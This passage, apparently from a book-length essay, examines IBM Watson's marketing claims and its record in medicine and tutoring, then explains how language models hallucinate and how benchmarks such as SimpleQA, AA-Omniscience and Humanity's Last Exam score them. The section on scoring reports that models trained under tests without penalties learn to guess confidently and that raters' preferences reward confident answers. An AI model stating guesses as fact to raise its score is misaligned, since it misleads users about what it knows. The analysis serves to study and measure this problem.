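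Schank's stronger objection was to the words "understand, reason and learn". He held that reasoning requires goals, plans, past experiences and an idea of what others believe, and nothing in IBM's public descriptions suggested that Watson had all of these. He also had a personal interest in the vocabulary, having founded Cognitive Systems in 1981 and published *The Cognitive Computer* in 1984. Fraud normally means deceiving someone deliberately for gain. Schank accused IBM of lying but gave no evidence of what its executives believed, or that the advertisements had misled any customer. His post supports a charge of serious exaggeration better than one of fraud.

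Some criticism came from people closer to the industry. Jérôme Pesenti, who had worked on Watson before becoming head of technology at benevolent.ai, told a symposium that AI was probably "two steps behind PR". The Register's *Robot overlords?* reports that he was talking about AI in general, though he added that "even Watson had its limits." Alexander Linden, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, criticised IBM directly and said he rolled his eyes when people claimed Watson would understand the world.

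Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was harsher. In Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017), he said that AI had become a marketing bandwagon and that there was "no bigger miscreant" than IBM Watson. He objected most to the claims about health care, which he said the data did not support.

Etzioni also said that he judges such claims by asking to see what a system can do, and that he becomes more sceptical when a company promises something complicated with many parts. He finds it much easier to believe that a program trained on plenty of data can make one narrow decision well. Watson the quiz player easily passes this test, since millions of people saw it win. "Outthink cancer" does badly on both counts, because cancer is many diseases and the slogan is too vague for a buyer to check.

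IBM defended itself by pointing to its customers. A representative told Fortune (2017) by email that it would be hard for any "serious person" to conclude that Watson was not working on some of society's most significant issues and making progress. She mentioned life sciences companies, retailers and financial firms that used it. A month earlier, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had called Watson "a joke" on television, according to MedCity News' *VC calls IBM Watson “a joke”* (2017). A list of paying customers is a fair answer to him. It does not answer Schank, because a bank can find a program useful whether or not the program understands anything. It also does not answer Etzioni, who wanted results.

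In his letter, Ng compared IBM's words from 2011 with a statement by Google DeepMind about AlphaGo, and pointed out that neither came from a company working on language models. He wrote that Watson and AlphaGo had moved AI forward but had also led some people to think the technology was more capable than it was. He thought language models were having the same effect and were still far from AGI. The comparison is a good reason to distrust promotional language, but it can't show that language models share Watson's limits, because that depends on how they work and what they can do.

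### One name for many programs

IBM had a strong commercial reason to use the Watson name widely. Its revenues were falling, and it hoped Watson would help reverse the decline, Vanian (2015) reported in *Bob Dylan gets tangled up in Big Blue*. Few business customers could judge a language-processing program on its technical merits, but many had heard of the computer that won *Jeopardy!* A new product with the same name started with some of that computer's reputation.

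The number of Watson products grew quickly. In *The Rise of Cognitive Business*, Kelly (2015) wrote that the original Watson had been a single application based on five core technologies. By October 2015 the name covered 28 services, including ones for visual recognition, inferring personality and weighing trade-offs. Kelly called each service "a different mode of thinking".

This wording made a collection of narrow systems look like one general system. When a person can recognise a face, describe someone's character and weigh two options, we assume that one mind has all three abilities and can combine them. IBM's services were separate programs that developers could choose from, and selling an image classifier under the Watson name did not enable the quiz machine to process images.

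Gil's testimony had a similar effect. He introduced five examples as ways companies were using Watson, but he named Watson in only three. The fourth was an irrigation system, developed by IBM researchers and the Gallo winery, that used 20 percent less water for each pound of grapes. A senator could easily have thought that the machine from the quiz show was controlling the irrigation. The fifth was a set of predictive models that saved a large retailer $7.5 million over eight days of holiday shopping.

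The systems sold under the Watson brand did share some technology. IBM told the White House that it was generalising the components underlying its specialised systems to make new ones easier to build. Reusing components saves work, but developers have to carry them over from one system to another, so improving the tax assistant would not by itself improve the flower assistant.

The campaign seems to have worked as advertising. IBM and Ogilvy claimed almost 30 million views on YouTube and a rise from sixth to first place among preferred IT companies. They also reported that 77 percent of the decision makers who saw the advertisements wanted to contact IBM. These figures come from an award entry that does not explain how they were measured. The entry also credits the campaign with a rally in IBM's share price, which could have had many other causes.

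IBM (2019) asked the US standards agency NIST to recognise AI as "an emerging general-purpose technology". Economists use this phrase for technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in most industries. It does not imply general intelligence, since thousands of narrow programs could together make AI useful in most industries. The Watson brand was also a collection of narrow programs.

A 2021 press report excerpted on Slashdot described Watson as a set of software tools that companies use to automate basic tasks in areas such as accounting, payments and customer service. According to the report, many outside researchers had long dismissed Watson as mainly a branding campaign, but some of them thought the technology had recently improved greatly.

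## How well did Watson work outside the quiz show?

IBM's promises to its customers depended on its Jeopardy! methods working on other tasks. The first test of this came in mid-2008, before the televised match, when IBM and Carnegie Mellon University adapted DeepQA to the questions of TREC, the research evaluation in which PIQUANT had done well.

### From one set of short questions to another

Before Ferrucci and colleagues adapted it, DeepQA answered about 35 percent of the TREC questions correctly. They added components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that identify the type of answer a question calls for and find phrases of that type in the text. They also trained a new ranking model on TREC questions, which gave more weight to the scorers that were most useful for those questions. Choosing and fitting the borrowed components took only a few weeks, and accuracy rose above 60 percent. PIQUANT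 and OpenEphyra, which were designed for TREC, both scored below 50 percent.

The team repeated the experiment in 2010 with a better version of DeepQA. The system scored 51 percent before adaptation and 67 percent afterward, nearly as high as on Jeopardy! clues. This time the adaptation also reused part of what a model had learned from Jeopardy! questions.

The scores before adaptation are the best evidence of transfer. While the team worked on Jeopardy! between 2008 and 2010, the unadapted system's score on TREC rose by about 16 percentage points. This supports the team's claim that it was building general language tools as well as techniques for one game. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that they ran only one adaptation experiment.

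Moving DeepQA from Jeopardy! to TREC questions was a small change, because both call for short factual answers. Every stage of the system kept its purpose, from the search for candidate answers to the final confidence score. People decided which components to borrow and which questions to train on. The change was more like a crossword solver getting used to another newspaper's clues than someone learning a new job.

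### Medicine in quiz form

In MDNews' *An Exclusive Interview With Dave Ferrucci* (2011), Ferrucci said the Watson project had not set out to transform health care, but medicine became its most prominent use after the match. In *Clinical Decision Support*, a set of IBM Research slides, Kohn (2012) listed the ways Jeopardy! had shaped the existing system. It worked only in English, took questions from one person at a time, had to respond in three seconds and used a fixed collection of text. A doctor can wait longer than three seconds but needs a collection that keeps up with new research.

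*Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!*, by Ferrucci, Levas and others, describes the team's own test of Watson in medicine. The test used Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz that the American College of Physicians runs for doctors in training. The quiz includes factoid questions on specialised subjects, such as which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease (the answer is the APC gene).

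In slides published by NIST, someone who helped train the medical Watson describes how the team adapted the system. They added medical reference works such as the Merck Manual, trained Watson on 5,000 Doctor's Dilemma questions so that it could learn new weights for its scorers, and wrote new components for medical language. They had to compromise when choosing texts, because the most reliable sources are not always the most recent.

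William Hersh, who studies medical search at Oregon Health & Science University, reviewed a test of Watson in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine* (2013). The test used 188 questions that Watson had not seen. The right answer was among the baseline system's first ten answers for 49 percent of the questions, and among the fully adapted system's first ten for 77 percent.

A Jeopardy! contestant must give a single answer, but a doctor can use a list of possibilities. Herbert Chase of Columbia University, who tested Watson with two of his students, told Medical Xpress (2011) that they wanted the five most likely illnesses, in any order. When they entered "fever, weight loss, joint pain, skin rash", Watson offered three or four diagnoses that Chase called incredibly accurate. Chase knew the subject, so his opinion carries some weight, but he gave no count of successes and failures.

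Hersh was glad to see a proper evaluation but had three complaints. The paper did not compare Watson with existing tools such as Google or the medical search engine PubMed. When he typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the right answer was in the top result each time. The paper also did not print the 188 test questions, so readers could not judge how hard they were. Finally, no doctor had used the system to make a decision.

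Three sample questions are too few to show that Google was as good as Watson, but without a comparison, Watson's 77 percent doesn't show that it was better than a search engine either. The improvement from 49 to 77 percent does show that people could adapt DeepQA to a new subject by supplying texts, training questions and some new components, though the task still took the form of a quiz.

### When the question describes a patient

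Patients rarely present a doctor with a factoid question. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes "scenario-based questions", which require collecting facts from several documents and applying them to a particular case. In one example, a 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes has failing kidneys. Her blood is low in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, but her red blood cells look normal. The task is to work out what is wrong.

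No textbook mentions this woman, so answering requires combining three facts. Low haemoglobin indicates anaemia, a shortage of the hormone erythropoietin causes a kind of anaemia in which the red blood cells look normal, and the kidneys produce this hormone. Together these facts suggest that she is short of erythropoietin.

The IBM team asked medical experts how they solve such problems. Many drew a diagram that led from the symptoms through possible causes to a conclusion, and WatsonPaths imitated this. It extracted the findings from the description and asked Watson a short question about each, such as what type 1 diabetes causes. Watson was bad at the original question but better at these. WatsonPaths added the answers to a diagram and used Watson's confidence as the strength of each link. Then it calculated how strongly the whole diagram supported each possible conclusion.

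Lally and colleagues tested WatsonPaths on 500 multiple-choice questions from materials for medical exams, each with about five options, and left out questions that required looking at an image. They compared it with the medical version of Watson, which received the whole description at once, and with a simple search program, which counted how often each option appeared in the passages it found.

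| Method | All 500 questions | 156 questions asking for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 19.8% | not given |
| Simple search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Medical Watson | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Medical Watson beat simple search by more than 11 percentage points, so some of its ability carried over. But it got well over half the questions wrong even though the right answer was always among the options. According to Lally and colleagues, Watson did well on short questions in which one phrase pointed strongly to the diagnosis. WatsonPaths did better when another finding ruled out the obvious diagnosis or the obvious diagnosis left a symptom unexplained.

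Irrelevant details also misled Watson, because it treated every part of a question as potentially relevant. This approach suits Jeopardy!, whose writers have little room for unnecessary words, but works poorly for medical records.

The WatsonPaths component that extracted findings and the links between them from a description missed about a third of what it should have found. Every statement in the diagram had to be true or false, so WatsonPaths would have needed a major extension to reason explicitly about events and how they are related. The exam questions were easier to handle than real patients because the question writers had provided the relevant facts and made sure that one option was correct.

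### Advice on treating cancer

IBM sold hospitals a system called Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. IBM developed it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. One of them, Mark Kris, said in IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Watson Goes to Med School* that he was looking forward to late 2013, when Watson would be fully trained. Commercial use began in 2015. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) put the training at more than four years.

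Doctors supplied the system with training cases that set the standard for its advice. For breast cancer, it could consider 270 attributes, such as tumour features, earlier treatments and family history. It sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", marked in green, yellow and red. It also searched journals and guidelines for evidence to show the doctor.

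By the end of 2015, Watson for Oncology searched a library of nearly 15 million pages. But according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*, it based its recommendations on its training by the Sloan Kettering doctors in how to treat patients with particular characteristics, not on its own insights from the library. The quiz machine, by contrast, found its answers in text. A customer who had heard how many pages Watson could search might easily have misunderstood where the advice came from.

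Hospitals usually tested the system by comparing its advice with the decisions of their own specialists. The table gives some of the results. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports the Indian and Thai rates, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* describes the Shanghai study. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports the second Chinese result. The last row combines two studies that Zhou and colleagues analysed.

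| Country | Cancer | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | breast | 638 | 93% |
| Thailand | nine types | 590 | 80 to 81% |
| China (Shanghai) | colon and rectum | 250 | 91% |
| China (Mao and colleagues) | colon and rectum | 175 | 66.9% |
| China and South Korea | stomach | 107 | 57.9% |

The rates depend heavily on what counts as agreement. Zhou and colleagues combined nine studies from India, China and South Korea, seven of which gave full details for a total of 1,738 cases. The doctors had chosen a green treatment in 55 percent of these cases and a yellow one in 29 percent. Agreement was therefore 84 percent if yellow treatments counted and 55 percent if only green ones did. Watson advised against the doctors' choice in nearly 10 percent of the cases and did not offer it in about 6 percent.

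A high rate of agreement with doctors doesn't show that Watson helped anyone. When the local doctors chose the wrong treatment, the case counted as a success if Watson agreed and a failure if it recommended the right one. A system that always agreed with its users would score 100 percent but offer them nothing except perhaps reassurance. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret, because a treatment that suits a patient in New York may be unaffordable elsewhere. In one Chinese review, cost was the main reason doctors and Watson disagreed.

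To learn whether the advice improved patients' health, researchers would have to give it to some doctors and not to others, preferably at random, and compare how their patients fared. None of the nine studies did this. Mao and colleagues went further than most by looking at survival, which differed significantly between patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice and those whose treatment did not. But the researchers consulted Watson only after the patients had received the treatment their doctors recommended, so its advice can't have affected how long anyone lived. The two groups may also have differed from the start. In the meta-analysis, agreement on colorectal cancer was higher for patients under 70 or in better general condition, and such patients tend to live longer anyway.

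A better test took place at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) compared 313 pairs of treatments, with one in each pair chosen by the hospital's doctors and the other by Watson. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. For the rest, a panel of experienced cancer specialists judged both treatments without knowing which was Watson's.

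The panel rejected only Watson's treatment in 47 pairs, only the doctors' in 19, and both in 28. It therefore found Watson's treatment unacceptable in 75 of the 313 pairs, or 24 percent, and the doctors' in 47, or 15 percent. The panel members worked at the doctors' hospital and defined "acceptable" as consistent with its practices, which favoured the doctors. On the other hand, several of the researchers worked for IBM, and the study left out cases for which Watson's treatments were unavailable in Thailand.

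The panel's notes include cases in which Watson's advice was better than the treatment patients received and cases in which it was worse. A 70-year-old with advanced lung cancer had received only radiation to relieve symptoms, and the panel preferred the chemotherapy Watson recommended. For another lung cancer patient, Watson proposed a drug combination that included bevacizumab, which the panel rejected as too expensive and likely to cause bleeding. Watson's advice was worth a doctor's attention, but following it automatically would have made treatment worse by the panel's standard.

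### MD Anderson, unsafe advice and the sale

In 2012, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, began a separate project with IBM to build a Watson system called the Oncology Expert Advisor. The university system's auditors reviewed the project in November 2016 and reported that MD Anderson had paid outside firms $62.1 million, including about $39 million to IBM. The hospital had let the IBM contract end that autumn, and its doctors were not using the system to treat patients.

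The auditors criticised how MD Anderson had chosen its contractors, approved their fees and paid their invoices. They also found that nobody had connected the advisor to the hospital's new patient-record system. They said they were not judging the technology. IBM called the project a success and said MD Anderson could have put the advisor into use. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the project was badly managed, but only weak evidence about what Watson could do.

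In July 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson for Oncology. In one case, the system suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a warning about severe bleeding. Sloan Kettering replied that the case came from a test and did not involve a real patient. According to the documents, the bad recommendations resulted from training the system on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records.

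IBM answered that 230 hospitals were using Watson for Oncology and that it had repeatedly improved the software in response to doctors' comments and new evidence. John Kelly, who had written IBM's paper on cognitive computing, also published a defence in August 2018, rejecting the suggestion that patients had not benefited.

STAT did not show that Watson had harmed a patient, and finding bad advice is one purpose of testing. But the number of hospitals using a product is weak evidence that its advice is safe. The Bangkok panel's objection to bevacizumab suggests that the problem went beyond one internal test. In both cases the system proposed a drug that can be effective against lung cancer but gave too little weight to a reason for avoiding it.

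In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The companies did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg reported it was more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health companies for the division. Much of what it sold was databases and imaging software from those companies, so neither the price nor the loss measures Watson's ability to answer questions.

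### A tutor that students stopped answering

IBM's attempt to turn Watson into a tutor took the technology further from the quiz show than any of its medical projects. Satya Nitta, who led the work at IBM Research, described it to Toppo (2024) in *A Cautionary AI tale*. Nitta persuaded IBM to spend more than $100 million and assembled 130 technologists on four continents. The children's television producer Sesame Workshop and the textbook publisher Pearson joined as partners. One plan was a talking Elmo doll that would assess children's skills in short conversations. Nitta had told his superiors to expect the work to take 25 years, but the project was essentially over by 2017.

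Nitta's team tested the tutor's lessons in classrooms and in the laboratory. They wanted a real exchange, so they asked students to write answers in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Some students did, but others typed "IDK", for "I don't know". Those who responded wrote less and less, and usage fell. Nitta said the tutor had "little to no discernible impact" on learning.

Kristen DiCerbo, who spent more than a year on the project at Pearson, described a different problem. About 20 of her colleagues trained Watson on thousands of students' answers to textbook questions and had to persuade instructors to grade them. Watson seemed to work for the first few questions. But whenever a student asked something unexpected, it either had no answer or gave one that made no sense.

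Nitta concluded that the team had underestimated engagement. He said a human tutor follows how a student's view of a subject develops, and the conversation changes the tutor too. He did not see how that could happen with a "soulless bot". In 2024 he still considered tutoring a terrible use of AI.

Nitta's experience is good evidence about Watson, but he drew a conclusion about AI in general from one system that, by DiCerbo's account, could not handle an unexpected question. Students may have lost interest because the replies were poor, and better replies might have kept them. Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist at the research organisation Digital Promise, told Toppo that students lose interest in most educational software, which may also explain why they lost interest in Watson. Both Nitta and DiCerbo had a stake in the question by 2024, since Nitta ran a company that sold AI assistants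 for teachers and DiCerbo worked for Khan Academy, which offered an AI tutor.

### What the failures had in common with general intelligence

Watson's clearest weakness was with questions that had no single short answer. The WatsonPaths test supplied the answer options and involved no hospital bureaucracy, but medical Watson still got 58 percent of the questions wrong. It could not reliably combine several facts about one case, which medical students learn to do. The tutor also had to work out what students meant when they asked unexpected questions. These gaps in range and in the grasp of meaning would matter for any machine proposed as generally intelligent.

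Missing training data is partly the same kind of problem. Researchers could move Watson to TREC and Doctor's Dilemma because other people had already written large sets of questions with agreed answers. Lally and colleagues had no adequate set for the small questions that WatsonPaths generated, so they trained on 1,039 Doctor's Dilemma questions instead. A quiz question has one best answer, while a question such as "What causes hypertension?" has many right ones. A new employee can usually learn a task from an explanation and a few examples. Watson needed thousands of marked answers in each new field, which is evidence that it had little ability to learn new tasks.

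For some questions, however, no one yet knew the right answer. When specialists in Bangkok and New York prefer different treatments, more examples of what either group prefers will not show which treatment is better. Even a brilliant human adviser would have to wait for clinical trial results.

Patient records caused both kinds of difficulty. According to slides published by NIST, IBM examined US Department of Veterans Affairs records going back more than 15 years and found that doctors had copied and pasted text from note to note, misspelled words and used inconsistent abbreviations. Doctors also added to each patient's list of problems but seldom removed anything, so the lists often contradicted themselves. Editors prevent most of these faults in an encyclopedia. An experienced doctor can guess that a cough recorded years ago has cleared up, so Watson's trouble with such notes partly reflects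 its limited knowledge of the world. But many patients' records were also scattered among several hospitals, and privacy rules kept the department's data inside its own network. A more intelligent machine would have had the same trouble getting access to them.

Poor management and poor integration into daily work could have made any product fail, however clever. MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. According to the same slides, it proposed an acceptable treatment in 69 percent of cases, a better rate than most specialists achieved. Doctors never used it in practice, largely because entering one patient's details took more than half an hour. Shortliffe later co-wrote the Bangkok study, in which trained nurses had to type each patient's details into Watson by hand.

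## How do language models answer questions differently from Watson?

IBM had to train Watson on thousands of marked answers and write new components for each new subject. Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on nearly any subject without that preparation. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems.

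### Facts stored in weights

Watson searched a stored library for every clue, but a language model has no such library. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs huge amounts of text through the network, which predicts what comes next at each point. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. The fact that Ford pardoned Nixon helps to predict many sentences about 1974, so training leaves some trace of it in the weights. But nobody enters the fact directly, and a programmer can't look it up or correct it as easily as an entry in one of Watson's databases.

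The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole sequence is a product:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

When someone asks a question, a language model's neural network takes it as the starting text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on all the tokens so far. A simple program picks one token, usually from among the most probable, and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

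Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which can make them fail at something a child can do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A model may receive the word as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 reliably gets such questions right because it first writes the letters out and checks them one by one.

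A language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called step-by-step reasoning. Whatever the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so it can use its own intermediate results. Many models can also search the web, using a program that runs the query and adds the pages it finds to the text. A model with search is more like Watson, since both look for passages about the question. But the model reads the passages with the same network that writes the answer, while Watson passed them to more than 50 separate scorers.

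### The pardon clue in both designs

The table compares how Watson and a language model handle the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." In this example, the language model works without search, and Watson's confidence figures are the invented ones used earlier.

| Stage | Watson | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clue | Programs analyse the grammar and identify "he" as the part to replace | The network processes all the tokens of the clue together |
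| Finding an answer | Searches its stored texts and collects hundreds of candidates, including Ford and Nixon | Computes from its weights which tokens are likely to come next |
| Telling Ford from Nixon | A scorer compares who pardoned whom in the clue and in a passage | The same weights take account of word order and of what training left about 1974 |
| Judging the answer | A formula turns the scores into a confidence, 0.75 for Nixon and 0.15 for Ford | No separate step is necessary |
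| Responding | Buzzes if the confidence is high enough | Writes "Richard Nixon", or says that it does not know |

A language model assigns probabilities to wordings. Suppose the first token of the answer is "Richard" with probability 0.6 and "Nixon" with probability 0.3, and that after "Richard" the next token is "Nixon" with probability 0.99. The probability that the model names Nixon is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3, or about 0.89. Watson likewise had to merge "JFK" with "John F. Kennedy". Even the merged figure is only the probability that the model will say "Nixon". It can serve as a confidence score only if answers with that probability are right about that often.

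Watson could also show the passage that supported its answer. A model that answers from its weights has no such passage, and may invent a source if asked for one. One example from Kalai and Vempala is a reference to an article that does not exist.

The most important difference is what developers built or trained each system to do. IBM's team wrote and tuned Watson's components to find and rank short answers. Pretraining is much less specific. The network learns to predict text that includes encyclopedias, computer programs, translations and conversations, and it needs some skill at each to predict them all well. The network that names Nixon can therefore also explain why Ford pardoned him, translate the explanation into Portuguese, write a program that sorts presidents by the number of pardons they granted, and respond to the user's objections. DeepQA could do none of this, and IBM would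 have had to build other systems for translation and programming.

This is a large gain in range, one of the four meanings of "the gap", and it came from shared training instead of separate engineering for each task. It also removes a safeguard, because Watson took the phrases it gave as answers almost entirely from existing text, while a language model can write a whole paragraph about Ford's motives as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

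### Why training produces false statements

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Their explanation of such errors starts with an easier task. Imagine a test that consists half of true statements and half of randomly chosen false ones, where the task is to say which are which. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that for a model fresh from pretraining,

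rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the test) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining tends to keep it small. If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones at all, it will get about half the test wrong, so nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

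A language model can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. The model can learn a person's birthday only from a text that mentions it, and one mention may not be enough. The theory predicts that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday questions, even if every statement in the text is true.

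The proof concerns models that imitate their training text, which a model doesn't have to keep doing. For example, one that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain summary of the research, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It adds that recognising its limits may be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right.

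### When a guess pays

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

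On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. If two models know the same facts, the one that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than one that sometimes says "I don't know".

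Under the scoring of Jeopardy!, by contrast, guessing pays only when p is above one half, which is roughly where Watson set its threshold for buzzing. If a wrong answer costs k points,

p − (1 − p)k > 0 whenever p > k/(1 + k)

Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers choose a confidence threshold, t, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). The designers would state both in the instructions, so that the model can decline to answer when its confidence is below t.

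| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 (as on Jeopardy!) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The paper gives 2 as the penalty for the 75 percent threshold, but this must be a mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67 percent under the paper's formula.

Ordinary tests put language models in much the same position on every question as Watson was in during Final Jeopardy, when it had to answer and offered Toronto. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Human preferences may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during training often prefer confident,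 fluent ones to hedged ones, and the model learns to give the answers they prefer.

The arithmetic is correct, but it describes the best strategy for someone taking a test. Developers can train a model by different rules from those in public tests, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that models guess for this reason. OpenAI writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but that scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. This is plausible, though three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and it suits a developer to blame the whole field's scoring methods.

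Web search reduces hallucinations but doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting letters.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

Some tests of short factual questions count wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a single percentage doesn't show how much a model guessed. The best known is OpenAI's SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its questions as written to be difficult for GPT-4, each with a single indisputable answer. The researchers wanted to find out whether models "know what they know".

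*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up successor to SimpleQA, aims to measure the knowledge held in a model's weights. Its marking rules show how hard it is to score answers that express doubt. If a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children and says that most people would answer Malia and Sasha but that it isn't sure, it gets full credit because it settles on one answer. A model that lists several possible answers without choosing one is marked as not having attempted the question.

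Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a newer and broader test called AA-Omniscience, which covers business, law, health, software and other fields. It uses the same scoring as Jeopardy!, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for no answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models take it without any tools.

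The table combines results from both tests. The SimpleQA figures date from 2025 and come from OpenAI and from Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that tracks published scores. The later figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which gives some directly and provides enough data to calculate the rest. Its last column of answers includes partly correct ones.

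| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | −8 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

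OpenAI's two small models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, give the clearest support for the guessing argument. The two have about the same knowledge, and o4-mini scores two points higher when only right answers count. But it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, because it almost never abstains. Developers can evidently train a model to abstain more often while losing very few right answers.

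The leading models of autumn 2026 differ in the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model on AA-Omniscience, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two times out of three. Gemini 4 Carbon did so only 11 percent of the time, and it scores higher than Fable when wrong answers are penalized.

Carbon's record resembles a good quiz player's. It answered roughly 63 percent of the questions and was right on about 93 percent of those, while Jennings averaged 62 and 92 percent during his winning streak. The comparison is loose, since the questions were different and Jennings had to beat two opponents to the buzzer. Still, it shows that a language model can combine broad knowledge with the restraint to leave questions unanswered when unsure, which was the hardest thing for IBM's team to achieve.

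Scoreboards have also begun to reward models for avoiding hallucinations. Artificial Analysis ranks models by an overall index that gives 10 percent of its weight to the number of correct answers on AA-Omniscience and another 5 percent to avoiding hallucinations on that test. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but the index also gives 10 percent to a version of Humanity's Last Exam, on which abstaining earns nothing.

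### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from more than 100 subjects. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that language models had passed 90 percent on popular older tests, so those tests were no longer much use for comparing the best models.

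Specialists from about 50 countries wrote the questions. Each needed a single answer that was easy to check but hard to find by searching the web. One asks for the name of Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, and others require translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), more than 70,000 attempted submissions yielded about 13,000 questions that the leading models of the time failed to answer correctly. Experts then reduced these to the final set.

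The first scores were very low. SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) gives 2.7 percent for GPT-4o, 4.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8 percent for OpenAI's o1, the best of the first group. This was partly because the makers had thrown out every question that the leading models could answer. The same models would have done better on a random sample of equally advanced questions.

The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* called it plausible that a model would score above 50 percent on its test by the end of 2025. The record was still 48.4 percent in February 2026, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 61.4 percent. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* still listed it first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1 percent.

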